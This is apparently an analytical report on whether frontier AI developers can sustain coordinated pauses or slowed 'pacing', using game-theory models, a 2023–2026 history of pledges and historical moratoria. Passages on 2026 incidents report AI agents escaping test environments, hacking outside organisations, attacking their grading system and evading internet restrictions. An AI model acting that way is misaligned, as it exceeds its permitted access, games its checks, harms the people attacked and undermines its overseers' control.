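The threat to race works only if firms notice a breach in time. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys an AI system, after a fixed lag L. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of (1 − g)L over a rival that is still pacing. The rival can race too once it finds out, but both firms then move at the same top speed, so the gap never closes.

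A longer lag therefore makes cheating more profitable. With the table's numbers, pacing survives a lag of up to about 8 years if the hazard is 8 per cent, but only about 2 years if it is 6 per cent. At 5 per cent, it survives no lag. These periods are long because the invented profits change slowly. If all the yearly rates were ten times higher, the 2-year limit would shrink to about 11 weeks. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. But when progress is hidden, racing is also a possible equilibrium, however high the hazard.

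Delaying a release, as Anthropic did for four months with Mythos, creates this kind of lag unless the company discloses what the model can do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside a company, such as METR, could shorten or remove the lag. The evaluators that Amodei agreed to admit in September would make restraint easier to sustain if their findings reach the company's rivals.

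### "We stop if you stop"

A company can try to reach the cooperative outcome by announcing a conditional pledge to stop only if its rivals verifiably stop. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI systems that design their own successors, set out the conditions for such a pause. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The arrangement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

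Anthropic wrote that if systems for checking all this existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other frontier developers verifiably did so too. This wording is more cautious than Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, which takes it as a market leader's statement that it is prepared to halt its most lucrative work. "We expect" is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, and the checking systems do not exist yet. Anthropic could carry on training, or even decline to join a verified pause later, without breaking its word.

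The essay rejects a unilateral pause because it would change who leads without giving the world a process for deciding what to do next. If the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime, everyone could be less safe. Verification is the hardest condition to meet, because developers can hide training runs far more easily than states can hide missile silos, and a developer that kept training could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, described the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

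Other executives have said they are similarly willing, but in less detail. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reported that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training.

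Such remarks are weak evidence of what a company would do. A company that intends to keep training also has reason to sound willing to pause, because it benefits if its rivals believe it will stop. Fortune (2026) doubted that the developers would agree to a coordinated pause while three of the main ones were preparing to go public.

If every company pledges to pause only once the others do, they could all keep training without breaking their pledges. The pledges therefore need a common starting point, such as a date or a number of signatures.

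### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

A threshold pledge takes effect only when enough participants have signed it. Until then, signatories give up little. How well the pledge works depends on the threshold, as an invented example shows. Three developers share a market worth 150, and each training run lowers everyone's expected payoff by 30.

| How many developers train | Payoff to each that trains | Payoff to each that pauses |
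|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| One | 80 | −10 |
| Two | 10 | −50 |
| Three | −40 | – |

Without a pledge, each developer does better by training whatever the others do, so all three train and end up at −40. Suppose instead that a pledge takes effect only if all three sign, and that the signatories will keep it. A developer whose two rivals have signed then does better by signing too, because signing gets it 50, while refusing releases the others and leaves it at −40.

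If two signatures are enough, the same developer gets 80 instead of 50 by staying out while its rivals pause. The two signatories get −10 each, which is better than the −40 of a full race, so they might go ahead without it. But all three would rather be the one outside, so each may wait for the other two to sign. Requiring all three to sign removes the reward for holding out, but it also gives a veto to any developer that opposes a pause for other reasons, such as believing the danger is small.

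Employees could use the same device. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that staff sign a statement agreeing to stop capability work for at least K months if at least N employees from each frontier developer worldwide sign it. They could take leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but work only on safety. The proposal begins with a survey to find values of N and K that people would accept. The pause would not need the companies' consent, but the staff of any one developer could block it by not signing.

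Threshold pledges deal with participation, but someone still has to check compliance. Companies would also face the antitrust problem that any agreement to pause raises. Felstead adds that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as commitments, notifications and penalties for defection, are evidence of an agreement between competitors.

### Penalties only for those who promised

Companies may refuse to promise anything if a promise exposes them to punishment. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) examine a scheme that allows them to refuse. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Unsafe development is cheaper and s times as fast as safe development (s > 1), but it risks a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's gains.

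If s is 1.5, two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time that two safe ones need. They gain more per unit of time than the safe pair as long as the probability of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, or about 33 per cent. Each developer has an incentive to be unsafe until the probability reaches 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78 per cent. Between those figures, the pair would do better if both were safe, but each still has an incentive to be unsafe.

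The study simulates a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best, and compares two systems of punishment. Punishing all unsafe development suppresses risk-taking even in much of the zone below 33 per cent, provided the punishment is effective and places little burden on whoever imposes it. Developers in that zone become safer but collectively worse off, which the study calls over-regulation.

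Under the alternative, two developers can first agree to be safe, and only those who agree and then cheat face a penalty. In the low-risk zone, developers decline to commit and keep taking risks. In the middle zone, just above it, the most successful strategy is to commit, be safe with a partner who also commits, punish cheats, and be unsafe with anyone who refuses. A developer who refuses avoids the penalty but gains no advantage over a slower rival. When punishment is not very effective, unsafe behaviour in the middle zone is less common than under punishment alone. The results are similar whether the other developer or an outside institution imposes the penalty.

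The finding depends heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. This is why a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of losing everything can count as good for the group. If a disaster at one developer would also harm its rivals and the public, a penalty on all dangerous training would prevent losses that the model leaves out. The argument against over-regulation is therefore stronger for ordinary product failures than for the catastrophes that a training pause is meant to prevent.

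Han and colleagues also model commitments only between pairs of developers, leaving larger groups to future work. In their model, a developer can be safe with one partner and unsafe with another, but a real developer can't pause a training run against only one rival.

### More rivals and different fears

Fudenberg and Koh also model only two firms. Their comparison between everyone racing and everyone pacing could extend to five, but the danger depends on the most capable developer, so one racer could undo the restraint of the other four. Retaliation also becomes less targeted. When two firms pace and one cheats, the other can respond by racing, which punishes only the cheat. With five, the same response also ends the pause for three firms that kept their word, and those three may prefer to overlook a small breach.

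Permanent pacing also requires a leader to let its rival catch up, which Amodei would be unlikely to accept if the rival were an authoritarian state. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government that values the lead for military reasons has more to lose by waiting than a firm that values only profits.

The model assumes that both firms agree about the hazard. If they disagree, the less worried firm can set the speed for both. Suppose, using the table's numbers, that one firm puts the hazard at 8 per cent a year and the other at 3. The less worried firm values racing at 12.5 and pacing at 10, so it races. The more worried firm would have preferred to pace, but it races too because 8 per cent is below the cutoff at which slowing down alone is worthwhile.

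The estimates that Gan collects are much further apart than that. They include 75 per cent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the typical researcher's 5 to 10 per cent. They describe different events, but if each applied to an 18-month takeoff, the average hazards would be about 92, 19 and 3 to 7 per cent a year. With cutoffs of 5 and 10 per cent, these beliefs fall into all three regions. The cutoffs would also be higher in a faster-growing industry. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, joint pacing would need a hazard of about 35 per cent, and only the most pessimistic estimate would support it. The model assumes that this growth continues forever, which is impossible in any industry, but companies would still have to fear a greater hazard to hold back from a more lucrative race.

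Companies may also agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whose AI is the danger. Felstead notes that each developer might believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going.

### Getting from racing to pacing

In the region where both racing and pacing are equilibria, the model doesn't predict which will occur. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead is exactly at the safety threshold. It slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows as well, both stay safe permanently and the leader has made a good decision. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its advantage for a brief period of safety, and its value is about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced from the start.

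Frontier developers are already racing, so each has grounds to expect the others to continue, which gives it a reason to continue too. According to Felstead, the 2023 open letter failed because no developer could be confident that the others would follow. A shared starting date, visible progress inside each company or a threshold pledge could change those expectations, but someone has to organise them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the frontier.

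## What AI developers have done with their pledges since 2023

No frontier developer is known to have stopped training to keep a promise to its rivals. Some have stopped for weeks at a time, usually after their AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into other organisations' computers. Developers have made several rounds of joint safety pledges since 2023, but most did not address the pace of training, and the few that did let each company decide when they applied.

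### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the March 2023 open letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted a six-month pause that included every key developer and that outsiders could verify. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

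The letter was a request, so it bound nobody. Most signatories had no training run to stop, so signing required little of them. Elon Musk, the best known of them, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, during the months when he wanted others to hold back. Its first model was weaker than GPT-4, so he stayed within the letter's terms. Google had announced in May that it was training Gemini, and it later claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) quotes Musk saying in September 2026 that he had sounded the alarm "for a long time".

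Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a reasonable objection to pausing for alignment research, but it applies less well to the rest of the letter's plan. Auditors and lawmakers could have begun their work without a dangerous model to practise on. Developers did not begin admitting embedded outside evaluators until the autumn of 2026.

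### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and eight more companies joined in September. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models could and couldn't do, research AI's harms to society, and apply AI to major social problems. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

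None of the eight commitments limited training. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to 16 companies' public disclosures, including those of Apple, which signed in 2024. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

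These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it said nothing about it. Companies also have good reason to keep the details of how they protect their weights from thieves. But a rival can't rely on a promise it can't check, so Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they keep their commitments in a way others can verify. More than three years after Anthropic signed, it cited the security of its weights as a reason for postponing a training run.

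### Seoul and the promise to stop

The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further by including a promise to stop. The sixteen initial signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to assess its models before and during training and to set thresholds beyond which the risk would be intolerable. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quotes the central promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

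Each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The signatories noted that their approaches might change as the science developed. A company that approached a threshold could therefore revise it, or continue training if it decided that its safeguards were adequate. ITPro also reported that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that developers can easily manipulate existing safety tests. The researchers thought testing was meaningless unless regulators could block a dangerous release.

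Many signatories did write the safety frameworks that the commitments called for, which is far easier than abandoning a model. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the Paris summit of February 2025, along with updates from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Two OpenAI models came closer to testing the promise in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in its own safety framework. It began releasing Astra two days later, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal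 tests. OpenAI made both decisions itself, and both were about whether to release models it had already built.

### Anthropic's own promise to pause

Wildeford argues that voluntary practices can show regulators what works, as airlines' own safety standards did before aviation authorities adopted them. He also warns that a company can withdraw a promise at any time with few immediate consequences. In 2018, after employee protests, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation.

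In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, and promised to pause training if the safeguards fell behind. It has since withdrawn that promise. In a March 2025 interview, Dario Amodei said the company's commitments had "held up pretty well" and compared its record favourably with that of other companies (transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

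In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It gave much the same reason in June for rejecting a unilateral pause.

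The reason is serious, but the exception releases Anthropic from its promise when competition is closest. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead would seldom require Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic changed the policy openly rather than breaking it in secret. Outsiders don't know how close the company was to having to pause. Rivals could not have based their own plans on the original promise, because Anthropic could remove it without their consent.

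### Stops after break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Some of the organisations that the two companies' models broke into that summer never noticed the intrusions, according to PYMNTS.

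Both companies then stopped some of their work. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and a Press Trust of India report on the September stop.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | Preceding incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July |
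| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments, announced 31 August | Break-ins at three organisations, disclosed 30 July |
| OpenAI | All other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | No end date, announced by 25 September | An agent in training got around internet restrictions on 20 September |

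The Associated Press instead attributed the last stop to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

OpenAI's trouble didn't make its competitors hold back their products. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, xAI followed with Grok 4.6 two days later, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, which Tech Trenches points out was ten days after Amodei had called for a slowdown. OpenAI launched Astra during the same period. These launches don't show what the companies were training at the time, because a model released in August has usually finished most of its training earlier.

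The two companies stopped within weeks of each other, but each acted individually. A company whose agents have just attacked someone can gain from a short stop whatever its rivals do, because it bears much of the risk of continuing. Another incident could bring lawsuits, lost customers and intervention by regulators. A collective pause also requires a developer to stop when the danger appeared at another company and its own customers have no complaint. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the attack on Hugging Face would have obliged OpenAI's competitors to pause work on similar models. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, but no agreement required any of them to.

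### Calls to pace the frontier

In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked for a coordinated approach before the companies' leaders did. The signatories did not promise to stop their own work, and their employers made no promises.

Amodei adopted the phrase in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate the development of its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

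Anthropic agreed to admit the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes his argument that companies should voluntarily set standards together while they wait for legislation, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly.

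For agreements between governments, including rival ones, Amodei described four levels, starting with the most feasible:

1. Governments ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
2. They agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They set a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.
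4. They substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, which Amodei calls full pacing or even a "pause".

He defends the speed limit by comparing it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. Only the fourth level would necessarily restrain training in general, and he considers it the hardest to achieve.

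In November, Amodei went further and called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies only if the United States or Anthropic paused alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would still object, the difficulty of getting China to join is not his decisive reason.

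### What the other executives agreed to

Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. He later said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have significant costs. According to Huamani and Chan, he also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that several OpenAI executives had suggested that leading developers should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown.

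Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

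ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. His example supports restraint by individual companies, but a company that delays its own launch has no influence over other companies' launches.

OpenAI's promise on evaluators was the only commitment in these replies that an outsider could check, and no company agreed to a limit on speed. Some critics disliked even the prospect of such a limit. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". The two governments that mattered most were also hostile. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper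 Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, he, Musk and Zuckerberg were at the White House with Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers of controls and audits respond fairly directly to the summer's break-ins. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the first layer, under which each company's internal controls monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls focus on cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking other systems. The other three layers (the internal team, the outside evaluator and the board committee) check that the controls work.

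Besides relying on "believe" and "should", the text lets the companies decide what counts as a "robust" control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass quite different examinations. PYMNTS adds that companies don't have to publish the results. Competitors would learn little about whether a company was being careful from an unpublished audit by an auditor it had chosen.

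The accord also does not address how fast companies may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Only six companies, all American, signed the accord, compared with 15 for the White House commitments of 2023 and 16, from several countries, at Seoul.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the accord as a flexible alternative to licensing because companies can change their methods as models change. Auditors may also find a flaw before it hurts anyone. If an accident happens, the companies' records could help a court distinguish recklessness from an unforeseen problem. The institute also suggests public promises may give federal regulators something to enforce. Zuckerberg, who had resisted the idea of a slowdown, called the accord "a significant positive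 step", as The Western Journal reported.

Even so, the Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to follow the standard. Courts might come to treat the standard as the industry's normal practice, but that would take time. Smaller companies also had no say in rules that might later govern them. The former CFIUS negotiator writing in Homeland Security Newswire considers the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments and says it does not change the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing frontier capabilities.

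Gan's model suggests how that incentive could undo some of the benefit of better audits. If the audits made safety research twice as productive and developers kept their research speed unchanged, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 32 per cent. But in the model the lower danger encourages developers to race harder, until nearly all their compute goes to capability research, and the risk falls only to 44 per cent. The audits would still be well worth having on those numbers, but the faster race would cancel more than a quarter of the safety gain. The accord might also achieve less than this, since Gan doesn't estimate how well its audits would work.

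### From October to December

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn, so the September promise had some practical effect. thezvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI with admitting evaluators but says that neither company has given them the full "employee-like" access it promised. He attributes this to the expense and trouble of protecting intellectual property. If he is right, even a promise that didn't slow training became harder to keep once it put that property at risk.

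Anthropic gave up more by postponing pretraining from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The company used the time to move dozens of engineers from capability work to security, monitoring and similar teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Amodei had asked what a developer would have done with extra time in 2023, and these steps are a fairly concrete answer, although the figures are Anthropic's own.

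Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google had probably trained the Gemini 4 models before Anthropic's delay began, and Anthropic did not fully disclose its reasons until 30 November, so Google had little opportunity to respond with a similar delay.

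Hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, but they did not announce a matching delay. Amodei had concluded that voluntary action by individual companies was not enough and that only a law could bring widespread compliance.

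## Voluntary moratoria in science, weapons testing and industry

Scientists, governments and companies in other fields have also tried restraint without a law to enforce it. Molecular biologists put off some genetic experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers stopped making H5N1 bird flu more contagious in 2012. The three nuclear powers of the 1950s suspended weapons tests for almost three years. Two American industries kept operating but policed their own safety after accidents turned the public against them. Chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care, and nuclear operators set up an inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

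| Case | Actors | Gain from breaking ranks | Visibility of a breach | Who stayed outside | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The few laboratories with the technique | Publishing first | High once published | Nobody known | A conference replaced it with safety rules |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments | Better weapons and a show of strength | High in the atmosphere, low for small tests underground | France | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
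| H5N1, 2012–13 | 39 researchers | Publishing first, at the risk of angering funders | High once published | Nobody known | The researchers ended it after a year |
| Responsible Care, from 1989 | About 180 companies | The cost of cleaning up | Low, because companies assessed themselves | Most chemical companies, though members made most of the output | Still running, with outside certification since 2005 |
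| INPO, from 1979 | Every US nuclear operator | Savings on training and upkeep | High to inspectors, low to the public | No US operator | Still running |

### Two halts in the laboratory

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. By 1974 they could insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied, and some scientists feared accidentally creating a new disease. That July, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in the journal *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They conceded that nobody had demonstrated the danger and that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile research.

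Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The halt lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such research, issued guidelines for its grant holders the following year.

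Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped to invent the recombinant DNA technique, so they were giving up their own lead by asking for the halt. Other biologists had little to gain by cheating, because biologists earn credit for an experiment by publishing it, and publication would have exposed the breach to the colleagues who judge their papers and grant applications. An AI company, by contrast, can earn money from a model without revealing when or how it was trained.

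The influenza researchers had a similar reason to show restraint, and a funder was watching them. H5N1 often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions that spread among ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 others agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals, and on any work with live strains that already spread in ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012).

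The NIH had paid for both studies, and it promised that US agencies conducting or funding this research would observe the pause too. The pause was voluntary, but the researchers had reason to expect government intervention if they refused. Fouchier admitted that he and the other organisers had worried about governments stopping the work.

The pause also left researchers free to publish. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, while the pause was still running, so both men received most of the scientific credit without breaking it. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over in countries that had dealt with the safety questions. Fouchier had work that the NIH didn't fund and planned to restart it within weeks, whereas Kawaoka had to wait for new US funding rules.

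The researchers observed the moratorium as promised, but they also decided when they had done enough to end it. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) that resuming was "premature and irresponsible" because no independent party had weighed the risks against the benefits. *Nature*'s editors agreed that such an assessment was missing, though they said the year's pause had improved scrutiny of the research.

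### Three governments stop testing

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and public fear of the fallout grew. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces what followed through declassified US documents. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to testing in March 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides of the Cold War concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

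In August 1958, the day after experts meeting in Geneva finished their report on detecting nuclear tests, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The year would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. All three governments rushed to carry out more tests in September and October before the moratorium began. Eisenhower let his pledge lapse at the end of 1959, but the United States still didn't test.

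The talks stalled over small underground explosions, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes. US negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, at first up to 20 times a year. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept at most two or three visits, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. US Air Force analysts made the dispute worse by overestimating how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, which made hidden tests seem much harder to pick out. Their work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

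France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. Joining would have been a greater sacrifice for France than for the members, because they already had tested weapons and France had none. The French tests did not end the moratorium immediately, probably because France's early bombs posed little threat to the members' lead in nuclear weapons.

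On 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Khrushchev's generals had been pressing him to do so, and the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories had put the same pressure on US presidents. Kennedy ordered underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until the following spring. When the United States and Britain called for an end to atmospheric tests, France dissociated itself from their statement, according to a telegram listed in the State Department's *September 1961*. The superpowers set off more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

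The Soviet Union broke the moratorium even though everyone could see the breach and a quick American response was predictable. In October, it exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons. Khrushchev wanted the West to notice, so the prospect of detection did not deter him. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model gain no lead by cheating in full view of a rival, but a government that wants to display its strength may still have a reason to cheat openly.

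### What the treaties changed

In 1963, the three governments turned part of the moratorium into law. The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It leaves out underground tests because the negotiators couldn't agree on how to check for them. A government could detect most of the banned explosions from outside the other's territory, so Khrushchev didn't have to admit inspectors.

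The treaty replaced a promise that a leader could abandon overnight with a binding commitment that required three months' notice to withdraw. All three original parties permanently stopped atmospheric testing, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The superpowers moved their tests underground, where testing became routine. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had accepted the treaty only after the White House met their conditions on further testing.

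More than 100 other countries signed the treaty, but China and France, the two whose programmes mattered most, did not. Kennedy had hoped that a ban would put pressure on China, but China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France held about 50 in the South Pacific, by Burr and Montford's count. Both countries later moved their tests underground but never joined the treaty.

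The Soviet Union halted all its nuclear tests in 1985 but resumed them in February 1987 because the United States had kept testing, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. New moratoria followed at the end of the Cold War. In 1996, all five established nuclear powers, including France and China, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

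That treaty has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, so any one of them can block it. A threshold pledge that needs every signature has the same weakness. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and all three have tested since. Signing a treaty creates some duty not to defeat its purpose, but this treaty's full ban and on-site inspections do not yet apply to anyone.

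Even so, the five signatories went more than 25 years without an openly acknowledged nuclear explosion, while the 1958 moratorium lasted less than three. Law can't explain much of the difference, since neither halt rested on a treaty in force. Testing had become less useful because the leading powers had decades of test results and could simulate explosions on computers. Detection had also improved, and by 2003 monitors could probably detect any explosion above one kiloton, even underground.

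### Chemical companies write a code

A company's only temptation may be to save money. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Few Americans distinguished between chemical companies, and the share who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

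The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code but had never done so, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties competitors can impose on each other.

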